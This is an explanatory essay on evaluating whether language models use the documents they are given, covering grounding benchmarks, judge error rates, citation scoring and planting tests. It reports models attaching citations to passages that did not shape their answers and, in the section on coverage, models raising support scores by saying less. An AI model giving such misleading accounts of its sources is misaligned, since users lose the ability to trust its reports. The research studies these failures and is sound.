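# How to tell whether a language model used the documents it was given

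## How a document can go unused while the answer looks fine

People often give a language model a text, such as a contract, a medical guideline or a set of search results, and want answers drawn from it. But the model can often produce a plausible answer from its training alone, and it sometimes does so even when it has the text. The wording of the answer may not show whether the model used the text. Researchers study this problem under names such as attribution, grounding and faithfulness, and they disagree about what counts as evidence that a model used a document.

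### How a document reaches an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, though the count varies with the language and the model. A model's context is all the text it receives for one answer: the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. The context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that the model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page in its Claude documentation, compares the window to a working memory and counts the model's answer against the same limit. Anthropic's newest models have windows of a million tokens.

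A 40-page contract fits easily in a window of that size. Anthropic's *PDF support* estimates that a PDF page typically contains 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text, so forty pages would take 60,000 to 120,000. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* gives a lower estimate of about 200 pages per 128,000 tokens, which would put the contract at about 26,000. Both estimates leave room to spare, but that shows only that the text can go in.

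Once the text is in the model's input, the model draws on it through attention. For each token it processes, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, at every layer. When it works on a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys, gives each earlier token a weight based on how well the two match, and blends the stored values using these weights. The keys and values reflect more than the word itself, and *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same question produces different ones depending on which document the model processed first. A clause on page 34 can therefore affect the answer, but only as far as the weights allow, and the relevant clause is not guaranteed a large weight.

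The model's other source of information is its parametric knowledge, also called its memory, which it learned in training and can state without a document. This knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) contrasts it with "activation memory", the information that the stored keys and values hold for the current text only. Both sources feed the same calculation, and the output token doesn't show which contributed more.

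Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection, puts the passages it finds into the context, and has the model answer from them. ChatGPT Enterprise, as OpenAI describes it, puts the first 110,000 tokens of a long document straight into the context and lets the model reach the rest only through a search. RAG rests on the assumption that a model given a relevant document will use it. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can verify this from the output alone, since the model may have seen the same document or facts in training.

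### One contract, four cases

Suppose a company gives a model a 40-page supplier contract and asks how much notice it must give to end the agreement. A clause on page 34 sets the period at 45 days. The model answers 30 days, which is the usual period in contracts of this kind.

In case A, page 34 never reached the model because the software in between cut the text to fit. This is silent truncation if the user gets no warning. It can happen well below the sizes that vendors advertise. According to Ollama's *Context length*, Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer, defaults to about 4,000 tokens on machines with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory, enough for a few pages. Other services choose what to leave out. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes an automatic setting that drops the least relevant material until the rest fits, which is sensible as long as it ranks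 page 34's relevance correctly.

In case B, the model's input included the page, but the model failed to use it. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the input grows. Where the clause appears may also matter, an effect known as position bias.

In case C the model registered the 45 days but relied on what it had learned about contracts in general instead of the clause. This is a knowledge conflict, in which a supplied document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. The strength of that knowledge strongly affects whether the model follows the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested such conflicts in a Llama model, which followed the context about 85% of the time when its knowledge of a fact was weak and 54% when it was strong.

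The company sees the same sentence in all three cases, but the fixes are quite different. A larger context window or a better upload tool would fix case A. Sending only the termination clauses might fix case B. Telling the model to prefer the contract over common practice could help in case C but not in case A, where the model has no clause to prefer.

In Case D, a different contract does set the period at 30 days. The model answers 30 by default, and the clause has no effect on its answer. Anyone who checks page 34 will find the answer confirmed. But the model would have answered 30 whatever period the clause set, so it will misread the next contract with an unusual term. The model may have the same disposition in Cases C and D, with only the contract differing. A company that tries the tool on twenty ordinary contracts will get twenty correct answers and learn very little about how it handles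 an unusual one.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested how common case D is by replacing a fact in the supplied passages with a false variant and asking the question again. A model that repeats the original value must have had it from memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory, so most of those claims did follow the passages. The models had at most about 15 billion parameters, and the questions were mainly factual ones about topics in Wikipedia, where a model remembers particular facts. A model's expectation of a standard contract term is looser, so the percentages may not apply to contracts.

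A correct answer is also weak evidence that a model read the documents because it may already have known the answer. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested six leading models on questions about a document collection without showing them any of the documents. Guessing at random on the yes-or-no and either-or questions would have produced correct answers to about 3% of the whole set. The models did better than chance on those questions because they already knew some of the answers.

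But not every wrong answer comes from memory. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia excerpts on famous subjects and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, leaving the structure and the questions unchanged. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models did worse on the invented versions, with drops of up to 15.7% on some types of question. But when a model failed on an invented version, it rarely gave the real-world answer. Familiarity with a subject evidently helps a model reason in some way other than by letting it recall the answer. The 30 days in the contract example probably came from the customary figure, but a model could also have taken the number from a clause about late payment.

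### Support and use

From here on, documents "support" a claim if they state or imply it, regardless of what produced the claim. A model "used" a document if the document's content causally influenced the answer.

Support is a relation between two pieces of text, so a lawyer can judge it by comparing the answer with the contract, without knowing anything about the model. Use depends on how the model produced the answer. A rough test is whether the answer would have been different if the clause had set a different number. By that test, the model did not use the clause in case C, even though it registered the clause, because the 45 days made no difference to the figure it gave. Use also varies between claims within one answer. For example, a model may copy the supplier's name from page 1 but give the notice period from memory.

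The distinction goes back at least to *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which observed that two research communities were using the word "attribution" for different things. One meant finding a source that supports an output (corroborative attribution), and the other meant finding the training data that influenced it (contributive attribution). *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) applied the same contrast to documents in the context. In its example, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that contains the same sentence. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced it from what it learned in training and then looked for a document that agreed, and the output is the same either way.

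For the contract, support and use combine as follows.

| | The model used the contract | The model did not use the contract |
|---|---|---|
| **The contract supports the answer** | The contract sets 45 days. The model takes the figure from the clause and answers 45. | Case D: the contract sets 30 days. The model answers 30 from habit. |
| **The contract does not support the answer** | The contract sets 45 days. The model takes a figure of 60 days from the payment clause and answers 60. | Cases A, B and C: the contract sets 45 days. The model answers 30. |

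Comparing the answer with the full contract reveals both errors in the bottom row. Case D passes the same comparison because the contract supports its answer.

The company in case D got the notice period it wanted, but how the model arrived at the figure still matters unless someone checks every answer against the page. People give a model a 40-page contract largely to avoid reading it, and they decide how far to trust the next answer by how the earlier ones turned out. That inference is sound only if the earlier answers depended on the contracts. For someone who does check every answer, it is enough that the page supports it, and case D is arguably not a fault.

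### Why fluency and confidence do not help

A model learned in training how people write about notice periods, so it can produce a well-formed sentence about one with or without the clause. The cases differ only in where the number in that sentence comes from. If anything, correct details around the number make an invented one harder to spot. In case A, the model still has the pages that weren't cut, so it can accurately name the parties and the governing law and then give a notice period it never saw.

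A model's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigns to each token it might write. Abbas and colleagues tested whether this probability, at the token carrying the disputed fact, could distinguish remembered claims from read ones. With the passages in the context, it did no better than chance on five of the six models. (The smallest model had too few remembered claims to interpret.) Their explanation is that a model already assigns a high probability to a fact it remembers, and a passage raises the probability of a fact it has just read, so the two probabilities are similar by the time it writes the answer.

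The probabilities become informative when Abbas and colleagues remove the passages and see what the model answers unaided, but they then measure what the model already knows. One model could produce the value unaided for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passage for 191 of those. Similarly, a model that knows 30 days is customary may still read the clause properly. The researchers examined only output probabilities, and signals deeper inside a model could carry more information.

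Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much either. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge whether items were "perceived" or "imagined" and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Across 72,000 ratings, correctness did not predict confidence. It did in another experiment, which tested memory within a single trial, so stated confidence is sometimes informative, but a user can't easily tell when. Asking which document mattered also works poorly. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B identified the document whose removal would most change its decision on only 26% of 200 questions.

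People who check such answers can also make mistakes by relying too heavily on a model's explanation. In a user study, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI answers using the full source document, passages retrieved from it by a search tool, or an explanation written by a language model. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, at comparable quality. They were also fast with the explanations, but relied on them too much and were less accurate. Checking the source text is therefore better, although it can show only whether the text supports the answer, not whether the model used it.

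Researchers and vendors have proposed five kinds of evidence that a model used a document: support for the answer in the text, the model's own citations, tests of whether changing the documents changes the answer, measurements of the model's internal activity, and checks on what text reached the model. They disagree about whether it is enough for a document to support the answer if the model didn't use it, how far to trust a model's citations, and whether internal signals show what a model used or only what it knew. They also disagree about how often current models fail in each of these ways, when a model should set a document aside, and whether training can reward real use of sources.

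## Checking the answer against the documents

One view holds that a model has handled its documents well if they support every claim in its answer. On this view, how the model arrived at a claim is a question for its developers. For example, someone who asks about a notice period needs the right figure and a way to confirm it, and a clause that states the figure provides both.

The view also has practical advantages. Anyone who has the answer and the documents can run the check, even on a commercial model whose internals are closed. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service to which a developer sends an answer and a list of fact texts. The sample request contains nothing about the model that wrote the answer. Another model can compare the answer with the documents, so the check scales to thousands of answers. By contrast, tests that change the documents require the original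 model to answer again, and reading its internals requires access to its parameters.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, gave this view a formal definition called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Earlier studies had each measured unsupported text differently and given human raters different instructions. In its simplest form, AIS applies to a sentence *s*, read at a time *t*, and a set of passages *P* that the system supplies with it. The sentence is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*".

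Human raters first decide whether they can interpret the sentence, and then whether the source supports it. "He was 25 years old" leaves open who was 25, and when. Rashkin and colleagues therefore evaluate the sentence's explicature, which is the full statement it makes in its conversation. In their example, the explicature is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The time *t* matters for sentences such as "The contract expires next year". In the contract example, the reply "30 days" becomes "The company must give 30 days' notice to end this agreement". Someone who has read page 34 would not say that this is true according to the contract.

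A passage can support a sentence without containing it. A paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, although the reader has to do the subtraction. How much outside knowledge a reader may add is less clear. Running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films add up to 558, but they support a claim about the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that it consists of these three films. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a difficult case because raters differ in what they know.

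AIS checks an answer against the source without testing whether the source is true, and leaves the source's quality to other measures. It also doesn't test whether the model used the source, although the paper describes attribution as "the accurate use of source documents to support generated text".

### From claims to a score

An automated check starts by splitting the answer into sentences or smaller claims. For example, "The agreement runs for two years and either party may end it on 30 days' notice" contains two claims, and a checker that works sentence by sentence gives both the same verdict even if only one is right.

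The checker then compares each piece with the documents. Some systems use an entailment model, a specialised classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. Others prompt a general-purpose language model to do this. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses general-purpose models because specialised classifiers either accept only short texts or cannot do the reasoning that some claims need.

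Researchers still train models specifically to check answers. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 90,000 examples to name the type of error in an answer, mark the wrong words and correct them. It distinguished faulty answers from sound ones with 89% accuracy on the team's own test set, in which half the answers were faulty. But the team had made the faulty answers by asking GPT-4o to add errors to correct ones, and errors that models make unprompted may be harder to find.

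One judge prompt that Jacovi and colleagues tested has the judge label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support, as with a greeting or an opinion. If the document says only that apples are red and bananas are yellow, "Bananas are green" is contradictory and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported. The judge must also copy out the relevant excerpt for each supported or contradictory sentence. It is instructed to be strict and to use only trivial world knowledge. This instruction is needed because the judge also has parametric knowledge, and could accept a 30-day notice period for the same reason that the first model wrote it.

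The last step is to combine the verdicts. A checker can report the share of claims that the documents support, or it can pass an answer only if they support every claim. The two methods can give very different numbers. If every answer made 20 claims, and each claim independently had a 98.5% chance of being supported, about 98.5% of the claims would be supported, but only about 74% of the answers would pass the stricter test.

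### FACTS Grounding

The best-known benchmark of this type is Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, which applies the stricter test. It has 1,719 prompts, half of them private so that developers can't train on them. Human writers based each request on a document from the web and added an instruction to answer only from that document. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long but average only 2,500, which is far shorter than a 40-page contract.

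*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's second version, which keeps the prompts and replaces the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each decide whether an answer is fully supported, which the benchmark calls "grounded", and the score is the average of the percentages of answers that each judge passes. Answers that evade the request count as failures. The benchmark uses more than one judge because models favour their own writing. In the first version, they rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models.

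In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9%, GPT-5 at 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below its predecessor, GPT-5. By late March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that reports leaderboard changes second-hand. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

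The top score in the first version was higher, at 83.6%, although the model that earned it, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, was older and weaker. Since the prompts are the same, the most likely explanation is that the new judges are stricter. So scores from the two versions are not comparable, and a company that runs its own check can expect its scores to change when it switches judges.

### How often the judges are wrong

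Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges on 320 answers that people had rated. Their reported precision and recall imply that 252 answers were grounded and 68 were not, and that the two chosen judges made the following errors.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers it passed | Grounded answers it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 (51%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 (32%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

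A judge that passed every answer would have been right on 79% of these answers, more often than either of the two. Accuracy is a poor guide when most answers are grounded, so the team chose its judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded answers. The three judges that Jacovi and colleagues selected for the first version had a similar weakness, passing between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded answers in a different test set.

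Errors this large limit what the leaderboard can show. If the rates in the table held for every model, a model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78%, and one with no grounded answers would score about 42%. A few models scored below 42%, so the rates probably vary between models. Still, a leading model that scores in the mid-70s may be close to the highest score possible with these judges.

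Judge models sometimes object to an answer's tone more than its content. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of RAG systems on Canadian case law, sorted the claims that a judge model had marked as unsupported and classed 38% of them as a "conversational penalty", meaning the judge had objected to sentences that introduced the documents or drew them together. Judging from the percentages, the sample was probably only about 26 claims. Other claims contained real errors that matter in law, such as "may not" where the document had "shall not".

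A judge can also overlook a small change that reverses the meaning. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which judges failed to react to edits that should have changed their verdict, and other research in which they accepted claims that the cited passage didn't support. The difference between 45 days and 30 is a small edit of this kind. The paper scores judges on their reasons as well as their verdicts, because in its task a judge can easily flag the right document for the wrong reason.

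### What a perfect score leaves out

Even a judge that made no errors would check only what the answer contains. Suppose a company gives a model ten supplier contracts and asks about their penalties for late delivery. The contracts contain 20 relevant facts. The answer makes six claims, each correctly stating a different one of those facts. Support is six out of six, or 100%. Coverage, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes, is six out of 20, or 30%. If each contract contains two of the facts, all six claims could come from three contracts, and the model may never have opened the other seven.

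A model can raise its support score by saying less. An answer that correctly states just one of the 20 facts has 100% support but only 5% coverage. This becomes a bigger problem when developers use support scores as a reward in training. Coverage doesn't penalize invented claims, so an answer that states all 20 facts and invents five more has full coverage but 80% support.

FACTS Grounding disqualifies the most obviously evasive answers. In one of its examples, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a report, and the answer says only that wind is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The document supports that answer, but a judge should disqualify it for not addressing the request. The first version disqualified an answer only when all three judges agreed, so it removed only the worst answers. These disqualifications lowered scores by 1% to 5%. An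 answer that described six of the 20 penalties in detail would probably have passed.

Measuring coverage properly requires a list of what the answer should have contained. The judge checks whether a claim is supported by searching the documents for it, but it can't search this way for a fact the answer omitted. Somebody therefore has to read the documents first and decide which facts are relevant.

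In *Summary of a Haystack* (2024), Laban and colleagues generated collections of about 100 documents in which chosen facts recurred, then asked models to summarise what the collection said on a question and to cite the documents. Because they had planted the facts, they knew which ones belonged in a full summary. This method gives a dependable list of what a summary should contain, but only for artificial documents.

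In more recent benchmarks, people write the list. For FACTS Multimodal, the part of the FACTS suite that asks questions about images, human annotators record the facts relevant to each question and mark some as essential. One question shows a locomotive and asks what it is and when it was introduced. An answer that identifies the locomotive but gets the year wrong covers one of two essential facts, or 50%. A separate verdict records whether the answer contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge.

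Models rank differently on the two measures. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest coverage, at 68.4%, but only 57.3% of its answers were free of contradictions. GPT-5 had lower coverage, at 59.9%, but 64.7% of its answers were free of contradictions. A company that chose between them on one score could pick the wrong one for its purpose. The questions were about pictures, so the results may not carry over to long documents. The coverage judge was also only moderately reliable. Its estimates of the share of essential facts covered had a rank correlation of 0.64 with those of human raters, where 1 would mean that both ranked the answers identically.

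Some rubrics combine omissions and unsupported claims in a single grade. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) includes one that grades an answer from one to five on whether it covers the essential points of a reference answer without inaccuracies, omissions or invented information. A grade of three could mean that the model left out half the penalties or that it made one up, and the company would want to know which.

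How much coverage an answer needs depends on the request. Xu and colleagues count an omission as an error only if the task calls for a complete account of the source. A question about one notice period calls for one fact, so the answer can leave out the other 39 pages of the contract. If the request is for every obligation in the contract, the answer needs to include them all, because a missing obligation could cost the company money.

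Coverage is also indirect evidence of whether the model used the documents. Low coverage doesn't show that the model ignored them, since it may have read all ten and chosen to report six facts. High coverage is more informative if the facts are obscure. A model that reports 18 of 20 penalty rates from unpublished contracts is very unlikely to have learned them in training. If the documents are famous or their terms are standard, the same coverage could come largely from memory.

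### The four contract cases

In cases A, B and C, a competent judge with the full contract finds the 45-day clause on page 34 and marks the 30-day answer as contradictory. Because the verdict is the same in all three, the company can't use it to decide which fix to apply.

The judge can easily end up without the full contract. If it receives the same shortened text that the model received in case A, it has no clause that contradicts the answer. A strict judge should still mark "30 days" as unsupported, but a 30-day payment term elsewhere could mislead it. The result is worse if the model answers that the contract sets no notice period, because the shortened text supports that false answer and the judge passes it. The judge should therefore work from the original file, not the text the model received. It must also be able to find page 34 in a long input, which the model failed to do in case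 B.

Case D still passes, however good the judge is, because the contract supports the answer. Yu and colleagues note the same limit in faithfulness measures for RAG, which detect only answers that visibly contradict the document.

FACTS Grounding has this problem too. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen the benchmark's documents in training, since the documents came from the internet. They reply that the requests are new, that no model has an advantage because every leading model trained on web data, and that the score measures whether a model answers from the document alone. The last claim is too strong. The instructions forbid the model to use what it learned in training, but a sentence it remembers will still pass as grounded if the document also contains it.

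Defenders of the support view can answer that case D harms nobody on that occasion, and that if the company checks every answer the same way, the check will reject the model's answer when it gets an unusual contract wrong.

The reply holds as long as the judge is reliable and has the full document. It fails when the company uses past scores to predict future ones. Suppose 90 of its 100 contracts set a period of 30 days. A model that always answers 30 has a support score of 90% and looks fairly dependable. If the company then moves into an industry where only half the contracts use that period, the score falls to 50% although the model has not changed. The same happens if suppliers revise the terms of existing contracts.

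The reply is also weaker when the judge makes mistakes. The model gives ten wrong answers on those first 100 contracts, and at the error rates in the FACTS test, the judge would miss between three and five of them. The real figure may be lower, because a single number is probably easier to check than the long answers in that test, but the company may act on any wrong notice period the judge misses. A model that read the clause would give fewer wrong answers for the judge to miss. The company can find out whether its model reads the clause by scoring the ten unusual contracts separately.

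## Asking the model to cite its sources

To check an answer about a 40-page contract, someone first has to find the right clause. A second view of good document use is that the model should do that work by saying which source each sentence came from, for instance by putting "page 34" after the notice period. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* that citations let readers verify claims easily, and that a model that follows the passages it cites should invent less. Their models cited 100-word passages, which are easier to check than the whole web pages that Bing Chat cited.

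Citations also make some omissions visible. If an answer about penalties in ten contracts cites only three, the reader can see which seven are missing and ask about them. A missing citation isn't necessarily a mistake, because the contract may have no penalty clause.

Citations also make some of the errors in the notice-period example easier to catch. If the model in case B or C answers 30 days and cites page 34, a reader who opens that page will find 45 days. In case A, the model never received the page, so it can cite only a page that contains something else.

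### How ALCE scores citations

Gao and colleagues built ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a benchmark that researchers still use. A system receives a question, retrieves passages from a large collection and writes an answer in which each statement, usually a sentence, can cite up to three passages. An entailment model then checks whether the cited passages support the statement.

Citation recall is the fraction of an answer's statements that have at least one citation and are supported by their cited passages, joined together. Despite its name, it doesn't measure coverage, which is how many of the relevant documents the answer used.

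Citation precision is 1 for a citation if the statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the statement on its own but the other cited passages together do.

A model might write "Either party may end the agreement on 45 days' written notice" and cite three passages. One lets either party end the agreement on 45 days' notice, another requires all notices to be in writing, and the last lists the parties' addresses. Together they support the sentence, so recall is 1. Neither passage about notice is enough alone, but the sentence needs both, so both citations count. The address list adds no support, so precision is two out of three. If the model cited only the address list, both scores would be zero.

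Human raters agreed with the automatic verdict on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. Precision is harder to judge automatically, partly because the entailment model has no category for partial support. A passage that supports half a sentence counts as irrelevant if the other citations already support the whole sentence.

In 2023, ChatGPT with five passages had a citation recall of 73.6% on ambiguous factual questions and 51.1% on "why" and "how" questions from Reddit. Later products did better on a different test, which measured how often the cited web page supported the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results on that test ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In Yu, Bai and colleagues' *C2-Cite* (2026), a model fine-tuned on answers with citations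 answered less correctly than one fine-tuned without them, although the team's own training method reduced the problem.

All these scores measure support, so a citation can score perfectly even if the cited passage played no part in producing the answer. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme case in which ChatGPT answered without any passages and a search tool then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On the ambiguous factual questions, the answers were nearly as correct as when ChatGPT had the passages, but citation recall fell to 26.7%. This might suggest that low citation scores can reveal when citations were added afterwards.

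A better citing tool removes most of that difference, at least when the model had the passages while writing its answer. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) removed the citations from answers that Llama-3.1-70B had written from supplied passages, and had a separate, much smaller model add new ones. The large model's own citations had scored 59.7 on ALCE's combined measure of precision and recall, and the replacements scored 59.8. The small model had no part in writing the answers, so it had no information about which passages had influenced them.

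### Correct but unfaithful

Wallat and colleagues turned this gap into a definition. A citation links a statement *s* to a document *a*, and it is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- *a* is among the documents the model received.
- *a* supports *s*.
- *a* had a causal influence on *s*.

ALCE tests whether a cited source supports the model's answer, but not whether the source influenced it. If the model in case D cites page 34, the citation is correct but unfaithful, because the clause had no effect on the figure. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, where the model produces an answer first and then attaches a source that appears to fit.

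They suspected that models look for such a source in a shallow way, for example by matching words. In their Berlin example, a second document says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that already knows the capital and scans for the word "Berlin" might cite that document too.

Causal influence is hard to observe, so Wallat and colleagues derived two signs of a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it another way. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should still point to the same document. Their experiment tests the second sign.

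### The planting test

The experiment used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained specifically to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. It had four steps:

1. The model answers a question from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, using five retrieved Wikipedia passages. It marks the words that each citation covers.
2. The researchers take one of these cited phrases, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to a different document.
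3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its context.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for that phrase.

The words "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated text give no information about penguins, so a model that cites that text is probably matching words. When the researchers planted the phrase in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but never cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These percentages cover only the runs in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer (63% to 70% of runs).

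Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but their experiment doesn't support a claim that broad. The 57% is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, which is little evidence about the citations in the original answers, where no phrases had been planted. The researchers also didn't report a control run with the same documents and no planted phrase, so the model might have cited a document it judged relevant in the second run even without the phrase.

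### Adding a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with that control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model received five passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The researchers then took the four consecutive words with the most characters from a sentence, added them to another passage and ran the model again.

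One question was who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in its context.

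To find out how many such citations the planted words caused, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which the model cites the passage without them:

*attributable rate* = *P*(cites the passage | words planted) − *P*(cites the passage | words not planted)

For retrieved passages that the model had left uncited, they could work out the second term, the control rate, without running the model again. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly. Because the model always picked its most probable next token, it would repeat its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that sentence. The control rate is therefore zero, and the whole measured rate is due to the planting.

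That rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions (52 of 371 sentences), 9.1% on QAMPARI, whose questions have lists as answers, and 14.8% on HAGRID, another set based on Wikipedia. Across the three datasets, it was about one sentence in eight. On RAGTruth, which uses other web text and has longer answers, it was only 2.9%. The researchers can't tell which of those differences matters, but a rate from one dataset doesn't describe a model in general.

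Inserting a passage from an unrelated question changes the context even without planted words, so the control had to be measured for these passages. Together, the models in the study cited the unaltered passage in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.

The control made the biggest difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Suppose the first sentence of an answer cites passage 2 and the second cites passage 3. The researchers plant words from the first sentence in passage 3 and count a success if the new answer cites passage 3 anywhere. But the answer would cite passage 3 for its second sentence even with nothing planted. The control rate is 100% because of how the researchers chose the passages. The raw rates of 79% to 90% are 10 to 21 points below the control, so they don't show that post-rationalization is common.

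Counting only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words avoids the problem. On that count, planting raised the citation rate by 11 to 20 points, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the selected phrase, so the problem doesn't by itself explain their 55%.

### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

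The two studies' figures, 57% and 14%, both concern relevant passages that the model left uncited, and both come from Natural Questions. The lower figure is not evidence that a better method corrected the earlier one, because the control in the newer study was zero and subtracting it changed nothing.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which is about fifteen times the size of the model Khan and Bhuyan tested and was trained specifically to cite. The studies also planted different text. Command R+ marks the words that a citation covers, so Wallat and colleagues could plant exactly those words, while Khan and Bhuyan had to choose words by their length.

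The scoring also differed. Wallat and colleagues left out runs in which the phrase didn't reappear, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted every sentence. Counting the omitted runs as failures to cite the planted document would lower the 57% to between 36% and 40%. That is still well above 14%, so scoring explains only part of the difference. The citation format may explain some of the rest. Command R+ can attach several documents to one phrase, so it could add the planted document and keep the original. The Qwen model could cite only one passage per sentence, so it had to drop the original citation to cite the planted document.

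### Search agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to find correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They compared the Qwen model with three search agents that other teams had trained from it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise a score called the reward. Each agent's reward was based on comparing its final answer with a reference answer, and one agent, R-Search, was also rewarded for steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on whether the agent cited the right passage.

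The table shows how often each model followed words planted in a passage that it had left uncited.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch differed slightly from the original model in both directions, and none of the differences was statistically significant. R-Search had a higher rate than the original model on all four datasets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 points.

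The study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven points, so it probably would have caught a large improvement but could easily have missed a shift of two or three points. On RAGTruth, the original rate was only 2.9%, so it couldn't have fallen by seven points.

The researchers turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair, but the agents hadn't been trained to work that way. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so its rate was calculated from a different set of questions. An agent might also cite sources differently when it chooses them itself.

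### What a moved citation proves

In the Batman example, the planted words changed the citation but not the answer. Unless the source of the answer also changed, at least one of the two citations named the wrong source. A model can therefore choose a citation based on wording rather than on where its answer came from.

They don't show where the answer came from. The model may have learned in training that Ledger played the Joker, or it may have taken this from the Ledger article in both runs and then cited inaccurately. Khan and Bhuyan say the model "did not use" the plot summary, which is very plausible, but they don't establish that it used its memory instead. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they similarly assume that inserting the extra text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. They did not check this inside the model.

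Khan and Bhuyan also raise a more charitable reading. They had told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the plot summary did contain the words of its answer, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following the instruction. They haven't checked by hand how often this reading fits. It seems weak for the Batman example, where the added phrase breaks off before naming a role and a far better source was available.

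A citation that doesn't change proves even less. A model could recall Ledger's name from memory, cite the article about him because it fits best, and ignore the planted words, so it would pass the test with an unfaithful citation. The 14% therefore isn't necessarily the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use, and the other 86% may include unfaithful ones. To find out whether the answer depended on a document, researchers have to change or remove the document and see whether the answer changes, as the ContextCite method does. SelfCite uses the same idea to train models to cite.

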